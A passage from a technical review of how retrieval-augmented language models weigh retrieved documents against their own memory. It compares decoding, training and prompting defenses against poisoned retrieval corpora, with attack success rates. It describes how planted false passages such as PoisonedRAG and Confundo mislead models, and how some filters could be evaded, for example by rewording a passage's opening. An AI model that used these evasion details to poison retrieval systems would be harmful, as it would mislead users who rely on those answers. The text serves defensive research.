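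Llama 3 8B scored 58.7% with the rule, compared with 55.7% and 53.5% with the two self-guided methods. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, Llama correctly recalled that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then accepted a document that named Philadelphia, because it had no information that he had been mayor anywhere else.

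Training narrowed that gap, raising the explicit method's score from 53.5% to 62.4%. For each question, Huang and colleagues had Llama write one line of reasoning for the right source and another for the wrong one, then trained it to prefer the first.

The confidence rule's results also varied widely between question sets. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, it raised accuracy with false documents from 23% to 88% and lowered accuracy with true ones by only 3 points. On ClashEval, it gained 16 points with false documents but lost 23 with true ones, so GPT-4o did worse overall than with the plain prompt. GPT-4o's calibration error was also largest on ClashEval. Tuning the threshold on other ClashEval questions turned this overall loss into a gain of 5 points over the plain prompt, but no single threshold suited every set. To choose a threshold, an operator would need labelled questions similar to those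 users ask, with a realistic share of false documents.

### A debate about the document

The method in *When to Trust Context*, called self-reflective debate, uses the model's confidence in its own answer only after judging the document unreasonable. One copy of the model receives the question and the document and defends the document's answer. A second copy receives only the question and argues for the closed-book answer. A third reads the exchange over several rounds and judges whether the document is reasonable. If the document is reasonable, the system gives the document's answer. If not, it gives the closed-book answer when the model's confidence in that answer is at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer.

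Zhou, Wu and colleagues chose a confidence cutoff of 0.90 after comparing confidence with how reliably five models recalled each fact. They called a fact highly known if at least 85% of a model's 32 sampled answers were correct. For every model, at least 88% of the answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more were about highly known facts.

They tested the method on 600 items from ClashEval, half with correct documents and half with altered ones. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. In the ordinary debate, three copies of the model all receive the document and revise their answers in turn.

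| Model | Prompt with four examples | Ordinary debate | Self-reflective debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

The improvement was large for Claude Haiku 3.5 and small or moderate for three other models, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly worse than with a simple prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 55% on altered documents and fell from 99% to 95% on correct ones.

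These scores may make the method look better than it is. The results imply 60 altered documents at each degree of alteration, yet several of the method's scores don't correspond to a whole number out of 60. One of them, 47.46%, is 28 out of 59. Zhou, Wu and colleagues may therefore have excluded the questions the system declined to answer, which would raise its measured accuracy. They also say the method outperforms rules based on confidence alone, but their tables include no such rule, so it is unclear how much the debate contributes.

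Debate is also slow. A five-round version with three copies of Llama took about seven hours to answer the 600 questions on three high-end GPUs, or 42 seconds per question. In a related set-up with GPT-4o, where both debaters and the judge saw the document, going from one round to five raised accuracy on correct documents from 70% to 96% but lowered it on altered ones from 57% to 45%. Small alterations became especially hard to catch with more rounds.

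### Popular facts and changed facts

Language models know much more about subjects that people have written a lot about. To measure this, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, created PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models from 2022 or earlier. The strongest, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered about 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, scored about 16% on those 4,000. The larger models' additional knowledge was mostly about popular subjects.

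Retrieval, by contrast, helped most with obscure subjects. Adding a retrieved passage corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions but turned correct answers into wrong ones for 10%. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system retrieve a passage only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best system that treated all questions alike.

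They measured accuracy rather than confidence, but confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so it is probably also highest on popular subjects. The confidence rule would then give the most protection on famous facts. On obscure ones, where people most need retrieval, a model using the rule would accept the document whether it was genuine or planted, so an attacker might not need to defeat the rule. In the tests by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, models followed false documents more than 70% of the time on facts they rarely or never recalled, even when the alteration was blatant.

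Recent events are another difficulty. ClashEval's news questions come from Associated Press articles published in March 2024. Wu and colleagues included them as examples of questions that models can't properly answer without a document. The table compares closed-book accuracy with average confidence, both in percent.

| Subject | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, confidence |
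|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 9 | 47 | 7 | 61 |
| Sports records | 63 | 50 | 38 | 76 |
| Drug dosages | 58 | 82 | 32 | 79 |
| Names | 45 | 85 | 17 | 77 |
| Places | 58 | 88 | 29 | 85 |
| Years | 54 | 77 | 16 | 72 |

Both models were less confident about news than about any other subject, but still far more confident than their accuracy justified. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would probably mean relying on the document for most news questions, whereas a threshold of 0.50 would keep many of the models' own wrong answers.

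A fact that has changed since training is harder to handle than a new event, because the question looks familiar. None of these studies measured confidence on changed facts separately. The closest test is FreshQA, where the confidence rule lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points when the documents were true, compared with 3 points on TriviaQA. But FreshQA also contains stable facts, so changed facts may not explain the whole difference.

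The problem arises because closed-book confidence depends only on the question and the model's weights, neither of which changes when the facts do. A model's confidence might be lower when the question is who holds a post that often changes hands, but it would be the same before and after a change.

Suppose OpenAI really did appoint a new chief executive after the model's training ended. With the same invented numbers, the model would still answer "Sam Altman" with a confidence of 0.97. Because this is above the threshold of 0.90, the rule would keep that answer and reject a true news report naming the successor, just as it rejected the planted passage about Cook. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would make the rule accept both the true report and the planted passage.

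## Can the preference for memory or documents be set by decoding or training?

The confidence rule picks between two finished answers. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing how the model chooses each token (its decoding) or by training it to treat documents differently. Both approaches can shift a model a long way towards its documents or its memory. But researchers designed most of these methods to make models follow documents more closely, which helps an attacker who has planted documents.

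### Combining two sets of scores

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combines the two sets of scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a version for retrieved text, context-aware decoding (CAD):

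score(y) = (1 + a) · s_with(y) − a · s_without(y)

Here s_with and s_without are the scores of token y with and without the document, and a is a number the developer sets. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding. A positive a raises the scores of tokens that the document made more likely and lowers the scores of those that were already likely without it.

Suppose a planted passage names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive, and each name is a single token. Cook scores 2 and Altman 1 with the passage, but Cook scores 0 and Altman 2 without it.

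| a | Cook | Altman | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | Cook |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Cook |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Cook |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Altman |
| −1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | Altman |

A positive a favors the document, and a negative a favors the model's memory. A small negative value may not change the answer. With these scores, the model answers "Altman" only when a is below −1/3. At −0.5 the formula averages the two runs, and at −1 it uses only the run without the document. If the passage were a true report of a new appointment, the scores could be the same, and positive values of a would give the right answer.

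Shi and colleagues wanted a positive a because models sometimes ignored correct documents. In their example, LLaMA reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 but still answers that it has won two. They set a to 1 for their tests on knowledge conflicts, including NQ-Swap, which uses the swapped-name method of Longpre and colleagues and counts the swapped-in name as the correct answer. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised the score of LLaMA 30B from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised the score on unaltered Natural Questions documents from 23.8% to 34.0%.

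A "correct" answer on NQ-Swap is a falsehood copied from the document, so CAD made false documents almost four times as effective. The swapped names were random, so this doesn't measure a real attack, but CAD would presumably make a planted passage more effective too.

### Adjusting the weight to the size of the conflict

CAD can also do harm when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right answer scores 5 both with and without the document, while an irrelevant word from the document scores 3 with it and 0 without it. With a set to 1, the right answer scores 5, but the irrelevant word scores 6 and wins. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure of this kind, in which CAD was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and produced a sentence about a man who had climbed its stairs.

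Their method, AdaCAD, calculates a new a for each token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

a = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the model's predictions with and without the document, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the OpenAI example it is 0.30, which gives Cook 2.6 and Altman 0.7.

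Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on NQ-Swap and on a conflict-free set, in which they had edited each document to contain the model's own answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the document, and also includes COIECD, another adaptive method.

| Decoding | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 |
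| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

AdaCAD avoided most of the damage that CAD did when the documents agreed with the model's own knowledge, but it also gained less than CAD when they conflicted. The highest weight it used in an answer averaged 0.45 with conflicting documents and 0.28 with the others, so the divergence is only a rough measure of conflict.

The divergence is never negative, so AdaCAD can only push the model towards the document, and it pushes hardest when the two sets of predictions differ most. The divergence is also symmetric (exchanging P and Q gives the same number), so it can't indicate which source is right. A planted passage that contradicts something the model knows well would tend to get a large weight.

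*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD. For each possible next token, COIECD takes the negative logarithm of its probability with the document, which is high for surprising tokens. It then subtracts the entropy of the predictions without the document, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Tokens whose result falls inside a certain band count as non-conflicting. With the default settings, these tokens keep their ordinary scores and the rest get CAD's scores with *a* = 1. COIECD thus switches CAD on or off for each token, whereas AdaCAD varies CAD's strength.

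Yuan and colleagues tested CAD and COIECD on ordinary questions whose documents contained the right answer, and separated out the questions on which the model's own knowledge conflicted with the document. With LLaMA 2 13B on Natural Questions, CAD gained 2.1 points on the conflicting questions but lost 5.6 on the others, while COIECD gained 1.4 and lost 0.7. COIECD's advantage on the conflicting questions nearly disappeared when the document was the top passage from a real retriever, which often lacks the answer. It scored 16.84%, compared with 16.80% for ordinary decoding.

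*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, a later method that combines three signals: a different divergence measure, the change in entropy after the model reads the document, and whether the document leads to one clear prediction.

### A control that works in both directions

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduces CK-PLUG, which can push a model towards either source. It first calculates the "confidence gain", the entropy of the next-token predictions without the document minus their entropy with it. If the result is negative, the document has made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict. In that case it discards all but the leading candidates for the token and rescores those that remain:

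score(y) = α · log p_without(y) + (1 − α) · log [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]

Only memory counts when α is 1, and only the document's effect on the probabilities counts when α is 0. At 0.5 the memory terms cancel out, so the tokens rank as they would in ordinary decoding. For the tokens the method changes, the ranking is the same as CAD's with a = 1/α − 2. An α of two-thirds corresponds to an a of −0.5, the setting that produced Altman in the first table.

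The main test used Natural Questions documents with false statements in place of the answers. For Llama 3 8B, the memorization ratio was 43.5% with ordinary decoding, 9.9% with α at 0 and 71.9% with α at 1. Setting α to 1 reduced the share of responses giving the document's false answer from 44% to 23% for Llama 3 8B and from 73% to 30% for Qwen2.5 7B. These are substantial reductions, but both models still often repeated the false answer.

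Rescoring every token instead of only those with a negative confidence gain made the output worse. With α at 1, the share of Llama's responses containing either the memory answer or the document's answer fell from 87% to 73%. The conflict detector therefore helps, although it can miss a conflict.

CK-PLUG can also set α automatically:

α = H_with / (H_with + H_without)

H_with and H_without are the entropies with and without the document. The method normally acts only when H_with is larger, so α is always above 0.5 and the adjustment always favours memory, whereas AdaCAD's always favours the document. In the OpenAI example, adding the planted passage raises entropy from 0.53 to 0.84 bits. This makes α 0.61, just enough to make Altman the preferred answer.

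A more convincing passage could still succeed. If it gave Cook a score of 4 instead of 2, entropy would fall to 0.28 bits, because the model would be more certain of Cook than it had been of Altman. CK-PLUG would detect no conflict and leave Cook as the answer. Rules that use the model's confidence after reading the passage have the same weakness.

The automatic mode's published results are for ordinary Wikipedia retrieval, where most documents are genuine, so they don't measure how well it resists poisoning. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, but fell from 86.4% to 86.1% on a fact-checking set. A slight preference for memory in uncertain cases evidently did little harm in these tests.

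The false documents used to test all four decoding methods were mostly made by substituting one answer for another. Xie and colleagues found that models resist swapped names more than coherent false passages, so such tests exaggerate the reliance on memory that CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD are meant to correct. They may also make CK-PLUG look like a better defense than it is, because a coherent passage is less likely to make the model uncertain. Some evidence against this comes from ConFiQA, a set with longer false passages, where CK-PLUG with α at 1 reduced Llama's use of the document's answer from 54% to 25%. But those passages weren't written by an attacker who had to get them retrieved or who knew about the defense.

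Each of these methods runs the model twice per token, which roughly doubles the computation. Each also needs the scores for the whole vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues point out that providers of commercial models often don't disclose these scores. A company that uses such a model through an interface may be unable to apply the methods itself.

### Training a model to handle conflicts

Training is an alternative that doesn't require a second run for every token. Two early methods from 2023, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) and DisentQA, train small models such as T5 on passages with altered facts. KAFT aims to make the model follow relevant documents. DisentQA has it give one answer from memory and another from the document, so the user can choose. If the document were poisoned, the user would see that the two answers disagree but would still have to find out which is right. Yuan and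 colleagues warn that such fine-tuning may damage a model's general language ability.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, leave the language model's own weights alone and train a small addition to it. Their method, TCR, gives the model three scores:

- how closely the document matches the question's topic
- how factually consistent the document is
- how likely the model is to be able to answer the question by itself

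Two encoders produce the first two scores. Ye and colleagues trained them on statements from Wikidata, each paired with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement. The first encoder learns to place the paraphrase and the contradiction near the original statement, since all three share a topic, while the second learns to place only the paraphrase near it. TCR then converts the three scores into a form the language model can read and puts them before the prompt, along with 20 "soft tokens", which are trained lists of numbers rather than words. This adds 0.3% to the model's parameters.

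This design has a gap because its formula for factual consistency compares the document with the question, and a question such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" contains no claim for the document to contradict. Only the third score uses the language model's own knowledge.

Ye and colleagues tested TCR on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, pairing each with a correct, an irrelevant or a conflicting passage. On the TriviaQA questions, TCR raised Llama 3 8B's "knowledge-gap recovery", a measure of how well documents fill gaps in the model's knowledge, from 42.4% to 69.2%, while KAFT reached only 43.7%. When irrelevant text made up 30% of the input, accuracy fell by 7.2 points with TCR and by 18.4 points with a plain prompt.

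Ye and colleagues report contradictory results for TCR on misleading passages. In the abstract, they say that TCR cut "misleading-context overrides", in which a false document replaces a right answer, by 29.3 points. Their results table marks lower values of this measure as better, but lists 19.5% for the plain prompt and 61.9% for TCR. Taken literally, TCR made the model about three times as easy to mislead. Elsewhere they treat a drop in the same measure as a loss, so the table may mark the wrong direction as better. Until they clear this up, TCR's results are poor evidence of resistance to poisoning.

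Their analysis of the third score is more informative. When the model seemed unlikely to answer correctly by itself (a score below 0.3), it replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time. When the score was above 0.7, the model did so 4% of the time. This behaviour closely resembles the confidence rule and would have the same drawback when the model's answer is outdated.

Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing the method. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which compares several of these methods on one benchmark, had to retrain TCR because the published code came without the trained parts or the training data. Before retraining, it had to fix three faults in the code.

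### Models with almost no memory of facts

A more radical approach is to prevent the model from learning facts during training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but may get a different one in the next, so the model can't connect facts about a person across documents. When someone asks a question, the system replaces the names in the question and the retrieved text, runs the model, and puts the real names back into its answer.

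Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design on the same amount of text, one on text with real names and the other on text with placeholders instead. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens, which is little by current standards. They then fine-tuned each model on each test's training questions.

The placeholders removed nearly all the factual memory the tests could detect. Closed-book accuracy was 11 to 40% for the ordinary models and 0.4 to 3.9% for the "knowledgeless" models, but the "knowledgeless" models were better at answering from retrieved text. These are the results for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens and given passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

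| Question set | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The knowledgeless model also declined to answer more often, in 19% of cases on Natural Questions compared with 11% for the ordinary model. The score rose more when the retriever had missed the right passage (from 54.3 to 62.7) than when it had found it (from 86.1 to 89.4). A model without stored facts is apparently less likely to guess when the information it needs is missing.

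The main experiments contain no planted falsehoods, however, and a false passage is a different problem from a missing one. In the OpenAI example, Altman and Cook would both reach the model as numbered placeholders, so it would have no knowledge of either man to check the planted passage against. It also couldn't repeat an outdated answer from memory, which makes the approach attractive where the operator controls the corpus and can vouch for its contents. Where an attacker can add documents, the model could compare the retrieved passages only with one another, and would need an outside source to catch a falsehood they all repeat.

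## How do poisoning defenses compare retrieved documents with the model's own answer?

Methods that adjust token scores need access that commercial providers often don't give, so several defenses compare the two sources using ordinary prompts. The model generates text from its own knowledge, then processes that text alongside the retrieved documents and selects which claims to keep. This needs no training and works with any model that follows instructions, but it takes a few extra calls per question.

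### Astute RAG

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024; ACL 2025) introduced a procedure that later defenses resemble. It was designed for poor retrieval rather than attackers, since roughly 70% of the retrieved passages in its tests didn't directly contain the right answer.

The model first writes a short passage from its own knowledge, or several if it has enough information. It then combines this text with the retrieved passages, keeping track of which ones it wrote. It groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones, sometimes over several rounds. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and picks the one it rates most reliable.

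In the OpenAI example, the passage from memory and the old Wikipedia passage would form a group supporting Altman, and the planted passage would be the only one supporting Cook. But if the attacker fills all five places, the model has to choose its own passage over five that agree with one another.

Zhou and colleagues used Astute RAG as a comparison for TrustRAG, and their results show this weakness. With Mistral Nemo 12B on HotpotQA, its attack success rate (ASR) was 24% with one planted passage and 61% with five. For GPT-4o the figures were 22% and 35%. Plain RAG did far worse with five planted passages, at 97% and 92%. (Their Llama scores for Astute RAG on MS-MARCO are identical to another defense's scores on HotpotQA, probably because of a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

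### TrustRAG's two stages

TrustRAG filters the retrieved passages before making a similar comparison. It embeds each passage and uses k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, to split the passages into two clusters. PoisonedRAG's passages for a given question all come from the same model and prompt, so they tend to be unusually alike. The filter therefore discards the passages in a cluster if they are close together and share much of their wording.

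This works when there are at least two planted passages to group. On Natural Questions, the filter's F1 score, which combines the share of planted passages it catches with the share of its removals that are correct, was 3% with one planted passage, 85% with two and 98% with five. Zhou and colleagues accept the low score for a single planted passage because stricter filtering would discard more legitimate passages, and they leave that case to the second stage. When no passages were planted, the filter still removed 15 to 29% of the passages, depending on the question set.

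The second stage uses three prompts. Suppose the retriever returns the Wikipedia passage on Altman, three pages about OpenAI that don't name its chief executive, and one planted passage about Cook.

1. **Internal knowledge.** The model sees only the question and writes a note of fewer than 50 words, or replies that it doesn't know. Here it writes that Sam Altman is the chief executive.
2. **Consolidation.** The model receives the note and the five passages, with instructions to exclude irrelevant or conflicting ones and favour the most consistent. The note and the Wikipedia passage agree, so the model should drop the passage about Cook as conflicting and the other three as irrelevant.
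3. **Self-assessment.** The model sees its note again, next to the consolidated text, which the prompt calls "external information" and describes as possibly untrustworthy. Both name Altman, so it answers "Sam Altman".

A true report naming a successor could meet the same fate as the planted passage if the other pages were out of date.

In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, which uses the same example, Zhou and colleagues write that the last step relies on either the model's memory or the documents, but not both. The published prompt is less strict and has the model give the best possible answer based on its assessment of the external information and on its own knowledge.

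The consolidated text can also contain the model's own note, even though the last prompt labels the text external. In one published example, the question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. After filtering, three passages remained, one about a catchphrase from the series and two about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also abbreviated to OC. The model discarded all three, which left only its note saying there were four seasons. In the last step, the model judged the "external information" trustworthy, partly because it matched the model's own knowledge. The answer was right, but the model had checked its note against a copy of the same note, and a wrong note could have passed the same way.

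In another example, one planted passage gives Levi's Stadium as the home of the San Jose Sharks ice hockey team. The model excluded it for naming the wrong stadium and kept a genuine passage that named the SAP Center, as did the model's note from memory. Because memory and the genuine passage agreed, it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough.

The consolidation prompt includes instructions to look for conflicts and to exclude passages that give a specific answer without context or seem to dictate a response. The exclusion rule presumably helps against planted instructions, whose success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA fell from 95% to 3%. It may also lead the model to exclude some planted facts because of how they are written rather than because they contradict its knowledge.

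*SeCon-RAG* (NeurIPS 2025) also has two stages. The first filters the retrieved documents by clustering them and comparing the entities, relationships and intentions in the question with those in the documents, so that it discards fewer useful documents. The second checks whether the question, the candidate answers and the retrieved text are consistent before the model gives its final answer.

### How much each part of TrustRAG contributes

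The table gives results for Mistral Nemo 12B with one PoisonedRAG passage per question. Each cell shows accuracy followed by ASR, in percent.

| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 57 / – | 70 / – | 70 / – |
| Plain RAG | 28 / 68 | 42 / 51 | 52 / 43 |
| Astute RAG | 60 / 24 | 69 / 10 | 77 / 16 |
| TrustRAG, cluster filter only | 38 / 54 | 46 / 40 | 50 / 44 |
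| TrustRAG, both stages | 74 / 13 | 67 / 11 | 84 / 12 |

On HotpotQA, the cluster filter removed the planted passage for only about one question in ten. Alone, it lowered the attack success rate by 14 points, and adding the second stage lowered it by another 41 points. With no planted passages, TrustRAG was as accurate as plain RAG for this model on all three question sets.

Zhou and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, again with accuracy followed by ASR.

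| Version | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 26 / 73 | 2 / 98 |
| Full TrustRAG | 82 / 9 | 83 / 2 |
| Without the cluster filter | 69 / 18 | 55 / 39 |
| Without the note from memory | 50 / 34 | 75 / 3 |
| Without self-assessment | 69 / 21 | 78 / 2 |
| Without the whole second stage | 43 / 50 | 67 / 6 |

The note from memory contributed more than the filter or the self-assessment when there was one planted passage, but the filter contributed most when there were five. Without the note, consolidation and self-assessment still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 50% to 34% with one planted passage, because the model could compare the documents with one another. The note mattered less on HotpotQA, where removing the note, the filter or the self-assessment raised the ASR from 18% to between 32% and 34%.

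A harder test of the second stage used five planted passages written in different styles, which makes them difficult to cluster. On HotpotQA, about half of the text left after filtering was planted. The attack success rate against Mistral was 18%, compared with 4% for the usual passages, and Mistral's accuracy was 74%. The comparison with the model's memory therefore worked fairly well even when the filter let many planted passages through.

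### Does the defended model still use its documents?

A defense could achieve a low attack success rate by ignoring the documents, so its accuracy has to be compared with the model's closed-book accuracy. On Natural Questions, Mistral scored 70% with no documents, 69% with clean documents, and 67% under attack with TrustRAG defending it. A system that discarded every document would have done at least as well, so this test can't distinguish a defense that chooses well between the two sources from one that ignores retrieval.

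HotpotQA looks like a better test, because the defended system scored 74% and the model without documents only 57%. But another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that most of this difference didn't come from the documents. When they planted five passages per question, those passages filled all five retrieval slots on HotpotQA, and the cluster filter removed essentially all of them. Mistral then had to answer almost entirely from its own knowledge, yet it scored 76%, compared with 75% with one planted passage and 78% with a clean corpus in the same series of tests.

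So Mistral seems to score about 76% on HotpotQA from memory when it answers through TrustRAG's prompts, compared with 57% in the closed-book row. Writing a note first may help it recall the answer. Longer responses are also more likely to contain the right answer somewhere, which would raise the score if answers are graded by text matching. By this estimate, clean documents add only about 2 points to the defended system, compared with 21 for the same model with a plain prompt. Running the full TrustRAG procedure with an empty list of documents would give a fairer baseline than the closed-book row.

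Llama appears to gain somewhat more from retrieval than Mistral. With TrustRAG, it scored 67% on HotpotQA with five planted passages and 74% with a clean corpus. Its closed-book score was 38%, so the choice of baseline matters even more for Llama than Mistral.

Questions that a model can't answer from memory avoid much of this problem. RAMDocs, a dataset built around entities that share a name, comes close to containing only such questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.8% on it without documents, 32.6% with plain RAG, 31.8% with Astute RAG and 39.6% with TrustRAG. So TrustRAG does use documents when the model can answer little from memory, though most of its answers were still wrong. NeoQA, with questions about invented news events, is a stricter test.

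Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG on RedditQA, the set of real posts with factual mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 27% to 72%, and its attack success rate fell from 44% to 12%. The result is more realistic because the mistakes come from ordinary users rather than an attack generator. But there is no closed-book score for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 72% the model could have reached by ignoring the posts.

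### Judging each document alone

TrustRAG compares all the passages in one prompt, where several planted passages can reinforce one another. TRIS, the defense by Bin Munir and colleagues, has the model judge each passage separately. It passes the 50 passages returned by the retriever through up to three layers:

- Layer 1 clusters the passages using a different encoder from the retriever's and keeps the largest cluster.
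- Layer 2 removes passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as those in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG do.
- Layer 3 compares the remaining passages with the model's closed-book answer.

In Layer 3 of TRIS, the model first answers the question without documents. It then summarises the relevant claim in each passage and classifies that claim as compatible with its answer, contradictory or uncertain. TRIS removes a passage only if it strongly contradicts the answer and shows no evidence of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure or the call fails, the passage stays. For example, Layer 3 abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training data ended.

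This caution protects legitimate documents, but it can also lead the model to keep planted ones. In the OpenAI example, the planted passage contradicts the closed-book answer "Altman" but describes a change of leadership in 2024. The model might take that as evidence of an update and keep the passage.

TRIS also uses the closed-book answer differently from TrustRAG, which shows its note from memory to the model that writes the final answer. In TRIS, the answer only helps filter passages, and the model then answers from those that remain. If a planted passage gets through, the model has no such note to compare it with.

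Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 100 questions per set and five planted passages per question. The cells again show accuracy followed by ASR.

| Question set | Clean corpus, no defense | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76 / – | 33 / 67 | 74 / 3 |
| HotpotQA | 74 / – | 13 / 87 | 58 / 14 |
| MS-MARCO | 82 / – | 32 / 64 | 76 / 4 |

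These results are weak evidence about comparison with memory, because the default version of TRIS runs Layer 3 only when the first two layers disagree. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested the layers separately on Natural Questions, Layer 2 alone lowered the ASR from 67% to 4%, while Layer 3 alone left it at 68%. Layer 2's simple check for a repeated question accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and an attacker can evade it by rewording the opening.

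Layer 3 did help against the white-box attack, in which the text written for the retriever no longer repeats the question, but mainly when combined with Layer 1. The ASR was about 74% with no defense, about 71% with Layer 3 alone, 57% with Layer 1 alone and 28% with both. Each layer may remove only some of the five planted passages, and the attack still succeeds if several remain. The memory check would then help only after another filter had removed some of them.

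Adding the third layer of checks sometimes weakened the defense. Against the black-box attack, ASR rose from 3% with the first two layers to 9% with all three on Natural Questions, and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to Layer 3 discarding honest passages, which leaves the model with less evidence against any planted passage that remains. HotpotQA's multi-passage questions are especially vulnerable to this.

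Judging passages individually is also slow. Layers 1 and 2 add about 12 milliseconds per question, compared with 2.9 seconds for Layer 3 alone and about 15 seconds for all three layers. TrustRAG makes three calls however many passages there are, and takes roughly twice as long as plain RAG.

### Why later tests of TrustRAG give different results

In their main comparison, Bin Munir and colleagues measured attack success rates against TrustRAG of 2% on Natural Questions, 11% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO. But they had switched off TrustRAG's language-model check, so these figures don't measure the effect of comparing documents with the model's own knowledge. In a smaller test with the check on, against attackers who adapt to the defense, TrustRAG and TRIS performed about equally. They also describe TrustRAG as ranking documents by a learned trust score, whereas the published system uses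 k-means clustering and requires no training.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, found almost no benefit from TrustRAG when they tested it on 241 questions from five sets, with one planted passage per question. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Question set | Plain RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 18.0 | 14.0 |
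| Natural Questions | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| MS-MARCO | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| Mean | 27.5 | 26.0 |

The difference is four questions out of 241. In other tests by Yu and colleagues with the same model, plain RAG's ASR on SciFact was 43% and 54% rather than 62%, so a gap of 1.5 points is well within the variation between runs. TrustRAG had no measurable effect in this set-up, although Zhou and colleagues had found large effects for every model they tested when one passage was planted.

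The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Attack.** Yu and colleagues used passages in the style of Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write falsehoods that remain effective after a RAG system has split, reranked or paraphrased them. PoisonedRAG's passages don't go through this training and may be easier to recognise.
- **Questions.** Nearly half of the successful attacks on plain RAG were on SciFact. One of its planted claims was that CDCA, a bile acid, increases energy expenditure. A model that doesn't know whether this is true can't use its memory to reject it.
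- **Model and retrieval.** Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat with ten retrieved passages. Zhou and colleagues used Mistral, Llama and GPT-4o with five.
- **Scoring.** In Yu and colleagues' tests, a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The rates reported by Zhou and colleagues probably include answers that merely mention it, which made a large difference in Dahal and Xiong's comparison of scoring methods.

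Scoring probably also partly explains why plain RAG had an ASR of only 29% on HotpotQA here, compared with 68% for Mistral in the original tests. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 4 of 49 questions without a defense, which left TrustRAG little to prevent.

The version of TrustRAG that Yu and colleagues tested may also differ from the published one. They describe it as scoring documents by consensus among sources, which resembles the consolidation step but not the comparison with a closed-book note. Their version declined to answer 27% of clean questions on average, and 46% on SciFact. The published version prompts the model for the best possible answer, and Zhou and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy for Mistral. Because all these conditions changed at once, we can't tell from the retest which of them mattered, but it does show that TrustRAG's published results may not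 carry over to another attack, model or subject.

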